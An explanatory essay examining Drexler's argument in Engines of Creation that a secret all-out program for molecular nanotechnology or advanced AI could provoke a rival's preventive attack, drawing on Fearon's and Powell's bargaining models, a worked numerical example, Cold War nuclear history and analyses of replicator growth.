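# Why an all-out unilateral program for a strategic technology could provoke a preemptive attack

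## Drexler's argument against an all-out unilateral effort

A strategic technology is one that could change the balance of military power between major states. A state that expects such a technology may put its maximum effort into developing it first, without its rivals' participation or consent. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the familiar precedent. Such an effort might make the state that runs it (the builder) safer, but it might also give the state that fears it (the rival) a reason to attack before the work is finished.

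In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that the second possibility deserved serious attention. The book explains what he expected from machines built with atomic precision, and most of it concerns technology. Chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival", turns to politics, where he admits that his conclusions are less certain. His case against an all-out unilateral effort fills a single paragraph of that chapter and contains several claims, some of them only partly stated.

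### The world of 1986

The book came out in 1986, the year the world's nuclear inventory peaked at about 70,300 warheads, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). That October, the American president, Ronald Reagan, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavík and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. They failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield. Gorbachev suspected that a working shield would give the United States a first-strike advantage, according to *Reagan and Gorbachev* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible. A large program had therefore already alarmed the rival even though it was publicly announced and officially defensive, and a promise to share the technology had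 done little to help.

Drexler was concerned with assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules under program control. As evidence that they were possible, he cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following instructions copied from DNA. He expected engineers to design their own protein machines and then use those to make better ones. An assembler that could copy itself would be a replicator, and a programmable replicator used as a weapon would act like a controllable germ. He expected advanced AI to speed up this work. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a one-year lead in using them would equal a million years of human engineering.

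No one had built an assembler when Drexler wrote, and some researchers have since doubted that anyone can. He later told the charity evaluator GiveWell, for its *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, that the technology he had in mind does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. The strategic argument depends on a rival believing that the builder may soon hold a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce the rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation. A machine well short of universal could produce that belief.

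Drexler calls whoever reaches the breakthrough first the "leading force" and those behind it "trailing forces." In chapter 11 he expects the leading force to gain an overwhelming, if temporary, military advantage. He adds that if the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, the leading force will probably use its strength to keep its opponents from catching up. In chapter 12 he identifies the leading force as the democracies taken together, because of their lead in software and biotechnology. A Soviet analyst who read both chapters could easily have concluded that if the Soviet Union lost the race, the democracies might use their advantage to keep it from catching up.

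### The alternatives

Drexler also considers six strategies other than unilateral advance. Personal restraint, in which individual researchers decline to do dangerous work, changes nothing because other people will do it. Local suppression, by law in one country or alliance, gives the lead to a more repressive state. He thinks this is worse than giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because an aggressive state could use the new technologies to occupy territory and rule people, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

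A verified worldwide ban seems more promising to Drexler, but it faces problems that nuclear arms control does not. Bombs need rare isotopes and large plants, whereas ordinary biochemistry and computing lead by small steps to nanotechnology and AI, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors also could not hope to find microscopic replicators or intangible software. Suppression by force would require one power to conquer and occupy hostile nuclear-armed states, and everyone would then have to trust the conqueror to hold back its own research forever.

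Another option is to let the technology come but keep the two sides even. A balance of power had kept a measure of peace for four decades, partly because a country could fall several years behind in technology and still hold its own militarily. Drexler writes that with swift replicators or advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal. Cooperative development, in which the democracies and the Soviet bloc share tools and information, could in principle keep the two sides level, and he finds it more practical than it sounds. But even a level balance can be unstable, because each side, like a frightened gunman facing another with weapons drawn, can remove the threat by shooting first.

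Drexler's proposal combines parts of most of these strategies in an effort to build active shields, which are automated defenses designed to protect without being usable for attack.

### The argument in steps

The paragraph on unilateral advance, taken apart, gives roughly this:

1. An all-out effort is too large and too long to hide. Too many people would work on it for too many years, so the rival's leaders would learn of it.
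2. The rival's intelligence analysts will read a secret military program as a search for a decisive weapon.
3. The rival expects to be at the builder's mercy once the program succeeds.
4. The rival can still attack now, at a cost it can bear.
5. So the risk of an attack rises while the program runs.

Drexler states the first two premises outright, saying that the analysts would fear something subtle but decisive, perhaps based on programmable "germs". He states the third in part when he says that the Soviet leadership would surely view a great Western breakthrough as a great threat, and the word "decisive" implies the rest. He conveys the fourth in one phrase, that the opponents might choose "to attack while they still could". He hedges the conclusion with "might" and "depending on the circumstances", and gives no probability.

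The first two premises matter in combination. Drexler denies that the democracies could keep a breakthrough perfectly secret. Moscow would learn from leaks that the program existed, but not what it was for. This partial knowledge is dangerous, whereas a program no one knew about would alarm no one, and one that everyone could inspect might cause little alarm. A large classified program is likely to become partly known whether or not its managers intend it.

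Drexler's claim that a major effort cannot stay hidden is in some tension with his case against a ban, where he worries that any laboratory, or eventually a hacker in a basement, might be on the verge of a breakthrough without anyone knowing. Both can be true if a rival can detect the scale of a program but not its progress. That reading strengthens premise 2, because analysts who can count the scientists but can't see their results will have to guess at them, and caution will push them toward assuming the worst.

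The same comparison makes premise 4 harder to defend. Drexler holds that the West could not stop Soviet research by military pressure alone and would have to conquer and occupy the country. The Soviets would seem to face the same problem in stopping a Western program. If the knowledge is spread across thousands of biochemists and programmers, bombing the known laboratories would do little more than delay the builder, leaving it angry, warned and still ahead. An attack that ended the threat would have to destroy the builder as a functioning state, which in 1986 meant a general nuclear war. Drexler never says which kind of attack he has in mind, though his argument depends heavily on it.

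This objection doesn't refute the premise, because whether a war is "bearable" depends on the alternative. A state that expects conquest or extermination may accept a terrible war today as the lesser evil, and theorists of war have since made this reasoning exact. But the objection does mean that the argument is strongest in two cases. In one, a limited strike or sabotage would set the program back a long way at modest risk. In the other, the rival is so sure of its coming ruin that almost any gamble looks better than waiting. The ordinary case, in which a frightened but uncertain rival faces a builder that can retaliate, falls between these, and Drexler's paragraph settles very little about it.

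### Keeping the lead without threatening anyone

Drexler still says it is important that the democracies keep their lead, and that they will be safest if they can "somehow combine this strength with clearly nonthreatening policies". He objects to making the effort all-out, secret and military.

At the end of the chapter, Drexler argues that the democracies' lead should be comfortable enough for them to proceed with caution, since people who feel they might lose a race may well panic. The institutions that run the work should be as open as their mission allows. They should also be designed so that their objectives are very hard to change, which would give even an opponent some confidence in what they will do next. The democracies should invite Soviet participation, and Drexler thinks the invitation would offer some reassurance even if Moscow refused. They should also avoid threatening any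 government's control over its own territory. If they do all this while staying strong, their opponents "will presumably see no advantage in attacking".

Drexler's argument relies heavily on "somehow" and "presumably." He concedes that insisting on leadership makes a nonthreatening posture doubly difficult, and his other advice makes it harder still. In chapter 11, his tactics for the leading force include destroying the records of how it made the first assemblers, so that no one else can easily follow, and in chapter 12 he repeats the call for secrecy about those details. The program he recommends would therefore be open about its purpose but keep its methods secret. When discussing how other nations might inspect a shield, he answers that knowing what a system does is different from knowing how to build it. That might satisfy a rival who already half-trusted the builder, but to one who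 did not, a program that destroyed its own records would look very much like what premise 2 describes.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

The attack in Drexler's scenario is preventive in the usual vocabulary of strategy, though people often call it preemptive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the other side is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the other side to be stronger later and would rather fight now. The Royal Australian Air Force makes a similar distinction, describing a pre-emptive strike as a response to an obvious threat of attack and a preventive strike as an attempt to keep an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack.

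The standard example of preemption is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, though Kurtulus (2007) challenges that label in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*. An example of prevention is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and the reactor was not yet running, so Israel was acting on what Iraq might be able to do years later.

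Drexler's Soviet leaders are in the position Israel was in before it bombed the Osirak reactor. They fear a weapon that does not exist yet, and they can see that their time to stop it is running out. Nothing in the passage suggests that they expect an imminent Western attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who restate the worry for AI, accordingly write of "preventive sabotage" by rivals. In the passage on cooperative development, by contrast, a shot by either gunman would be preemptive, because both already hold their weapons and each fears that the other is about to fire.

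The distinction affects what would reassure the rival. A builder can ease the fear of an imminent strike by standing its forces down and letting the other side watch. Those steps would not ease a fear about the future, because the rival might believe everything the builder says about its present intentions and still worry about what the same government, or the next one, will do with overwhelming power.

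### The security dilemma

The scenario rests on an older problem, the security dilemma, which Herz (1950) named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them gather power to be safe from one another. This makes the others less safe, so they gather power too, and no one ever has enough. Scholars usually quote the definition in Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which says that many of the steps a state takes to increase its own security reduce the security of others. His example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever Britain intended, a fleet that large could also raid any coast and cut off any colony.

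Jervis also thought that the severity of the dilemma depends largely on what a state stands to lose if it wrongly trusts a rival. States that can survive a surprise attack have a margin of time and error, so they need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. He cites the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Drexler's claim that a lag of one day could be fatal implies stakes like those the advocates feared. If he is right, states would lack the margin that, for Jervis, lets them stay calm.

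Jervis's account leaves room for a builder to soften the security dilemma by behaving well, as does Drexler's hope for clearly nonthreatening policies. Rosato (2026) leaves much less room in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. If he is right, open institutions and invitations to join may reduce a rival's fear but will not remove it.

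Rivals would have good reason to fear an all-out unilateral program, because Drexler himself predicts that the leading force would probably stop its opponents from catching up.

### The same danger without an enemy

By 1991 the Soviet threat was fading, and Drexler returned to the subject with two co-authors. Chapter 13, "Policy and Prospects", of *Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) sketches several futures as imaginable worlds rather than predictions. In one of them, a secret arms race develops even though there is no all-out military program at the start and no hostile power.

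The scenario begins with trade friction. A somewhat isolated Japan builds the first device for manipulating molecules, in a government-funded laboratory working with large Japanese companies. The project has not invited foreign researchers. Committees then decide to treat the details as proprietary, mostly confirming a choice they had already made when they picked the staff. The secrecy barely slows anyone down. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles and keeps its methods secret in the name of European competitiveness. The United States follows a year later, with Defense Department funding.

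Then the strategists start playing war games. The more they look, the more ways they find for a technologically superior power to make a safe first move, lethal or not, against all its opponents at once. Defenses seem possible in principle, "but not in time". No great power is particularly hostile, and all of them have been in a peaceful alliance, formal or informal, for years. But military planners have to deal with capabilities more than intentions, and the countries hide their work from one another because they are economic rivals. The technology matures as a set of weapons developed "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". The story stops before anyone uses them.

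Two things have changed since 1986. Secrecy now starts in commerce and carries over to the military. The likely attacker is whichever power pulls ahead and sees a chance to disarm the others with little loss to itself, rather than a laggard striking while it still can. In the story this is called preemptive, although much of what it describes, a leader acting before its rivals can catch up, is preventive in the sense used above. A story can't prove how states would behave, but this one shows that the danger may not require the Cold War's ideological enemy or a crash program. Mutual ignorance about a possibly decisive technology may be enough.

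The chapter also describes a scenario that ends well. The allies stay economically entangled, research groups publish their results, and joint work keeps each country informed about what the others are doing. Governments still start classified programs, but these fall behind because their researchers can only read the journals and cannot take part in the informal exchange of results that happens long before publication. The good outcome depends heavily on this lag. If a secret program could draw on everyone else's open work and still keep pace, planners in this scenario would have the same reason for suspicion as those in the other.

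## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war now

The rival in Drexler's scenario attacks because it expects to be weaker later. But a war would hurt the builder too, so the builder should be willing to offer the rival something to stay at peace. Explaining the attack therefore also requires showing why the two governments can't find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated the central puzzle about war as why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and both think that one of them has a 60 percent chance of taking all of it by force. A 60–40 split would give each side what it could expect from a war, without the deaths and debt. Slightly different splits would also leave both better off than fighting. Fearon argued that the usual explanations of war, including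 the security dilemma, don't explain why the states fail to agree on one of these splits. A declining state's fear of a rising one doesn't explain it either, since the rising state has good reason to offer concessions while it is still weak.

### Bad information and unenforceable promises

Fearon found two explanations persuasive. One is that leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that other governments don't, and they often gain by bluffing or hiding what they have. Better information might have prevented the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a more accurate view of its own army, but it couldn't convince the Russians of this without revealing how it planned to fight. The Russians remained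 confident and refused to compromise.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself today not to exploit the power it will have tomorrow. This problem can arise even when the two sides agree about who is stronger now, who will be stronger later and what each wants. The rising state would like to promise moderation, but no court can enforce the promise, and the state will gain by breaking it once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rising state is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

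Fearon also allowed that two sides might fight over a prize because it can't be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, answered that they could draw lots for it instead, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to honor the draw, so this too is a commitment problem.

Powell also pointed out that a lack of information explains some wars poorly. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty were the only obstacle to a settlement, learning more should have made one easier to reach.

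Drexler's argument contains both problems. Soviet analysts guessing at a secret program might overestimate it, and inspection could correct that mistake. But if they were right that the program would leave their country at the democracies' mercy, inspection would only confirm their fears.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Two states divide a prize in every period, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize for good.

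| Quantity | Value | Meaning in Drexler's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 1 per period | Whatever the two states dispute, possibly including the rival's independence |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | How much the next period counts relative to this one |
| Rival's chance of winning a war today | 0.4 | The rival can still attack |
| Rival's chance after the breakthrough | 0.05 | The builder has a decisive advantage |
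| Cost of war to the rival | 2 | What the rival must be prepared to bear |
| Rival's payoff if it submits | 0 | The builder takes the whole prize |
| Most the builder can offer this period | 1 | Anything more would be a promise about the future |
| *t* | Varies | The rival's belief that the program will succeed and that the builder will use it against the rival |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, today. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the rival. After the breakthrough, fighting would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5, so the rival would submit and get 0.

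If the rival waits, it can collect at most 1 this period. With probability *t* the builder then has its breakthrough and uses it, and the rival gets nothing more. Otherwise the rival keeps its present war value of 2, discounted because it comes a period later. Waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (1 − *t*) × 2.

The rival does better by fighting when this is less than 2, which happens when *t* exceeds 4/9, or about 44 percent.

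Below that level, the builder can keep the peace by making concessions, but they must grow with the rival's fear. If *t* is zero, conceding a fifth of the prize each period is enough. If *t* is 20 percent, the builder must give up 56 percent of the current prize, and at 4/9 it must give up all of it. Above 4/9, even the whole current prize is not enough, and the builder can add only promises.

To see why promises fail, suppose the rival is certain that the breakthrough is coming. A treaty giving it 30 percent of the prize forever would be worth 3 to the rival, more than it would get from war. The builder would keep 7, whereas war today would bring it 6 at best, before counting its own losses. Both would prefer the treaty, but the rival knows before it signs that after the breakthrough the builder could take the whole prize without a fight.

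Fearon noticed that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If the rival could commit itself to fighting after the breakthrough, even with no hope of winning, the builder would gain much less from its new strength, and the rival could wait instead of attacking now. In the example, no one would believe such a threat, because the rival would lose 1.5 by carrying it out and nothing by submitting.

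The result is sensitive to the cost of war. The rival would fight once *t* passed 26 percent if war cost it 1 instead of 2, and once *t* passed 63 percent if war cost it 2.5. If war cost it more than 3, the rival would never fight, because war would then be worth less than the 1 the rival can collect before submitting. A builder with a large nuclear arsenal can presumably raise that cost well above 3, which is the most serious difficulty for Drexler's premise that the rival could bear the cost of attacking.

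Several separate judgments go into *t*. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Powell's reasoning to the possibility that the United States will develop powerful AI well before anyone else. They note that a rival might doubt that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave the first claim a three-in-four chance, and gave each later claim the same chance assuming the earlier ones were true, its *t* would be 42 percent, just under the threshold in the example. A rival can thus think every step of the threat likely and still prefer to wait. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance well short of a guarantee might be enough to prevent a war.

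### Why speed matters

In the example, the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.05 all at once. Suppose instead that it is certain to fall by the same amount, but in five equal steps of 0.07, one each period. The builder can then prevent war by conceding 83 percent of the prize in the first period, 76 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third. After that, the rival is too weak to threaten war, so the builder does not have to concede anything. The rival ends up as weak as it would have been after a sudden breakthrough, but it would never have done better by fighting.

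When power shifts slowly, the builder can make up for the rival's small loss in each period with an immediate concession. A sudden shift would require the builder to compensate the rival for the entire loss, mostly by promising later concessions that the rival would no longer have the means to enforce.

Powell put this in general form. Peace saves what a war would destroy, and the two sides can bargain over that surplus. If power shifts by more than the surplus within a single period, no believable offer will satisfy the declining side. For this to happen between very patient states, when war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning would have to shift by more than 25 percentage points in one period.

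A "period" here is roughly the time two governments need to react to a change and reach a new bargain. If a lag of a day could be fatal, as Drexler thought, the whole shift could take place between two rounds of negotiation. If building and deploying the new weapons took a decade, the governments would have time for many bargains.

Whether the rival fights also depends on how long it expects the advantage to last. Suppose it is certain of the breakthrough but expects to recover its present position after five periods of getting nothing. Waiting is then worth about 2.06, slightly more than war, so the builder can still avoid war by making concessions. If recovery would take six periods, the rival fights. If the rival expected, as Drexler did, that the leading force would keep its opponents from catching up, it would have little reason to wait.

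According to Powell, preemptive attacks have the same structure. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Drexler's two gunmen are in this position. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often caused wars by themselves. He observed that European leaders in 1914 overestimated the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more likely that such advantages reduce the number of workable settlements and so make other disputes more dangerous.

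### Hidden programs and uncertain progress

In the models of Fearon and Powell, power shifts without either state choosing it, and both states foresee the shift. But a weapons program is a choice, and a state that starts one may try to hide it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this choice, with one state deciding whether to invest in military power and an adversary that may not find out.

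If the investment is perfectly visible, there is no war, because the adversary would attack as soon as the program began and so the state never begins it. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to reveal its new strength only once the program is complete. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists, so some of the resulting wars are mistakes. In an appendix, Debs and Monteiro prove that preventive war becomes less likely as the chance of detection rises.

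If the rival is bound to see an all-out effort and would attack because of it, a rational builder would not start one. Drexler's scenario therefore needs to explain why the builder goes ahead. The builder might underestimate the rival's fear, think the threat of attack is a bluff, or keep the program's purpose hidden even though its existence is plain.

In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe model a situation closer to Drexler's, in which the program is known but nobody knows when it will succeed. In each period the technology arrives with some probability, which may grow as the work advances. In their main case, one state already has the weapon and another is trying to copy it. The state that has the weapon fights only if the expected shift in power exceeds both sides' combined losses from war and is likely enough to come soon.

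While success seems distant, the rival prefers to put off the losses of war. It waits until the program looks close to completion, and so risks acting too late. Suppose that in the worked example *t* rises from 5 percent in the first period to 15, then 30, then 50. The rival would hold off for three periods and attack in the fourth. But the chance that the builder succeeds during those three periods is 43 percent, so even a rival fully prepared to fight may well wait too long. Bas and Coe suggest that the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, may have surprised the United States in this way.

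In this model, secrecy about progress protects the builder. If the rival could watch every step, it would know when only one remained, and would then have its strongest reason to attack. Without that information, it has to spread its guesses over many years, and may never think completion likely enough in any one of them to justify a war. Announcing that the work is going badly doesn't give the builder the same protection, because it would say so whether or not it were true, and the rival will ignore the claim unless it can check.

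*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro) and *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe) seem to disagree about openness because their models hold different things fixed. In *Known Unknowns*, openness keeps the peace by deterring the state from investing. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, the program goes ahead regardless, and the rival can use what it learns through openness to decide when to strike. A builder that opened its laboratories while continuing at full speed would therefore help its rival time an attack.

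Bas and Coe's model also covers Drexler's case, in which neither side has the technology yet. War can break out even then if one side is much more likely to benefit, or if the two expect to fight once either has it. War is less likely when no one has seen the technology at work. Few inventions change the balance of power much, so a state that knows little about the next one should expect a modest effect and has less reason to attack.

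By that reasoning, the Soviet leaders of 1986 should not have worried much about assemblers. The weak point is that an all-out military program is itself evidence that the technology is important. A rival might reasonably suppose that a government would not put its maximum effort into an average invention, and *t* depends more on how much weight the rival's analysts would give that inference than on any general rule about new technologies.

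Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, later combined the two kinds of uncertainty. In their model, one state can invest in nuclear weapons, and the other imperfectly observes both the effort and the progress. Unless the two reach a nonproliferation deal, the observing state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. The outcome depends largely on luck. The investing state may acquire the weapon by surprise, suspected progress may cause a crisis, or the observing state may start a war over a program that was less advanced than it believed.

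### Where the model is too simple

A rival whose fear has passed the threshold has a reason to fight but will not necessarily do so. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that any sufficient explanation would have to attribute the outbreak partly to chance. Fearon thought that preventive fears usually work together with other causes, mainly by making governments more willing to take risks.

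The models mostly treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. If the faction is likelier to keep its position by fighting and winning than by settling, it may prefer a large share of a damaged prize to a smaller share of an intact one. In the Soviet example, the decision would depend on the costs and payoffs to the Politburo, for which submission might be ruinous even if it were tolerable for most citizens. Leaders who expected to die in a nuclear exchange would be more inclined to submit.

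The example also fixes the size of the prize, whereas a strategic technology might enlarge it enormously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the possibility that growth driven by AI would largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. A builder that expected such wealth could afford to be generous, and a rival that understood this might lower its estimate of *t*. But the wealth would arrive after the breakthrough, when the builder no longer had to share it. A larger prize would also make a war today more worth winning if the winner could then develop the technology itself.

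The example leaves out the continuing expense of keeping the peace. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses this to show that a state may attack an opponent it could deter, because deterring it forever would cost more than one war. A long technology race could put both the builder and its rival in that position.

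The war value of 2 in the example depends on the winner taking everything permanently, which does not always happen. If the builder could recover from defeat and resume its program, fighting would be worth less and the threshold would rise. Bas and Coe set aside limited attacks that would only delay the other side, which they note would cost less but might fail and might need repeating. Sabotage matters most where full-scale war is out of the question, since it could cost the rival far less than the ceiling of 3. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by harming the other even though both would gain from restraint. The equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the competition less stable.

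The result depends most on the assumption that the rival can always submit for a payoff of 0. If the rival instead expected the builder, once armed, to attack no matter what the rival conceded, it would have to fight the hopeless war worth −1.5, and its threshold for attacking now would fall from 44 percent to about 25 percent. If it were certain of both the breakthrough and the later attack, it would fight today even if war meant losses of up to about 25, compared with 3 before, because waiting would only postpone those losses by one period. A builder's ability to retaliate therefore protects it much better against a rival that expects to lose its influence than against one that expects to be destroyed.

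## What would make a new technology decisive

In the worked example, the builder's breakthrough would leave the rival almost no chance of winning a war. Only an extraordinary technology could do that between two nuclear-armed states, because the builder would have to defeat or coerce the rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

Before 1945, a state usually had to beat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a larger army and economy gave it a great advantage. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy the cities without beating the army first. Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares great-power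 conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To be decisive, a new technology would have to let its builder destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, intercept nearly all of those the rival launched, or do some combination of the two. Better drones or faster economic growth would therefore not be enough.

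Stopping "nearly all" of a rival's warheads is a severe requirement. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, quotes a 1954 letter in which Winston Churchill told President Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would obliterate several million people in London. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 99 percent of them, and defenses stop 90 percent of the rest. Each warhead then has one chance in a thousand of arriving, but the chance that at least one arrives is about 26 percent. To reduce that to below 1 percent, the builder would have to cut each warhead's chance to about one in 30,000.

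The calculation unrealistically assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently of the others. A single submarine that escapes may carry dozens of warheads. But an attack that disabled the rival's command system might stop every missile at once, so the builder's best chance may be to find a flaw that all the rival's weapons share.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

American planners did not consider their monopoly on atomic bombs decisive, though it seems the likeliest example of a decisive advantage over another great power. For four years the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee to judge what an atomic air offensive would accomplish, and in May 1949 it reported that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

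In the emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December, Soviet armies would advance in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East despite the bombing. The Western allies, too weak to hold the continent, would have to keep Britain and North Africa, rebuild their strength and fight their way back, much as they had in 1944. According to Holloway, the fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow imagined a similar war.

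The United States could not defeat the Soviet Union with the bomb, and it was not willing to accept the likely loss of Western Europe in retaliation, even though no Soviet bomb could reach an American city.

The monopoly did little better as a means of coercion. Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union, but Stalin expected the Americans to exploit the bomb and decided not to yield, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". The Americans hoped the Soviets would be more pliable at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but they were more stubborn. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious but less willing to compromise, because its leaders feared looking easy to intimidate. The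 bomb also gave the United States the confidence to commit itself to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

The American nuclear monopoly's clearest effect was to speed up the Soviet bomb. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned a small research effort into a crash program. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely.

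While the lead lasted, some Americans wanted to use it. They were in the position of the declining state in Fearon's theory. Gentile writes in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that the idea of preventive war became widespread, though leaders were often cryptic in advocating it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first. He describes an attack on an enemy that already appears to threaten an air attack, which is close to preemption in the sense used above.

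The argument continued after the monopoly ended. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach American targets only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbors on merchant ships. In a speech that August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews favored going to war to secure peace, and the administration disowned the speech. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, traces American thinking about the shifting balance up to 1954. The title refers to a lead that loses value as the other side catches up.

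NSC 68, the policy paper that officials gave Truman in April 1950, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years. It recommended a rapid military build-up but rejected a preventive attack, partly because the Soviet Union would probably survive the bombing and still be able to dominate most of Eurasia. The American nuclear lead had frightened the Soviet Union into a crash program, but it was not decisive enough to make starting a war worthwhile.

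### Replicators

Drexler thought assemblers would be different mainly because they could produce weapons so fast. A state could design its weapons while it was still working on the first assembler, and begin making them in bulk as soon as it had one. Because assemblers would copy themselves, the state's military industry would double with every generation.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland worked through the military consequences in the late 1990s, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He suggested that an advanced replicator might copy itself in as little as 15 minutes. If the first one weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, 60 doublings would produce roughly a ton of replicators in 15 hours. Twenty more doublings would take another five hours and raise the total to about a million tons, while a competitor five hours behind would have only about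 one ton.

The result depends heavily on the copying time:

| Time to double | Time to grow from one ton to a million tons | Leader's advantage from a one-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 hours | Limited only by supplies of material and energy |
| 1 hour | 20 hours | About 17 million to 1, if supplies last |
| 1 day | 20 days | 2 to 1 |
| 1 week | 20 weeks | 1.1 to 1 |

Drexler's claim that a one-day lag could be fatal is therefore plausible for machines that copy themselves in minutes or hours. If doubling takes a week, a day's delay leaves the follower about 10 percent behind, and military rivals have tolerated much larger gaps. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower than his 15-minute figure and to need special feedstocks and facilities, such as vats of fluid.

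His main concern was a confrontation between rough equals. Each generation of replicators by which a state fell behind would put it at a two-to-one disadvantage, and he thought a lead of only a few to one might be enough to assure a successful first strike. Neither side could let the other begin a build-up alone. Once both had built up, their forces would mingle in the oceans and in space, where a side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the enemy before it reacted. Small sensors might be numerous enough to leave missile submarines nowhere to hide. In this account, a state could start a preemptive war without already having a decisive advantage, because striking first could create one.

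IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* also casts doubt on whether anything like Cold War deterrence would hold. It predicts that many countries would be able to design, test and stockpile powerful weapons cheaply. Because these countries could make their own goods, they would also trade less, which would give them less reason to stay on good terms.

Gubrud was much less convinced that one state could get far enough ahead to disarm all the others. Developing the technology early would be very expensive, so even a maximum effort would probably put a state ahead by a few years at most, and nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were highly refined. A nuclear power that fell behind could protect itself for a time by expanding its arsenal, perhaps to tens of thousands of warheads within a decade. It could also build weapons that spread radioactivity,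 which would damage tiny machines especially easily.

He rejected the idea that a programmable germ could win a war, because such a germ would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose forces no longer depended on people. This greatly weakens Drexler's own example of what Soviet analysts might fear, though they may not have known this in 1986.

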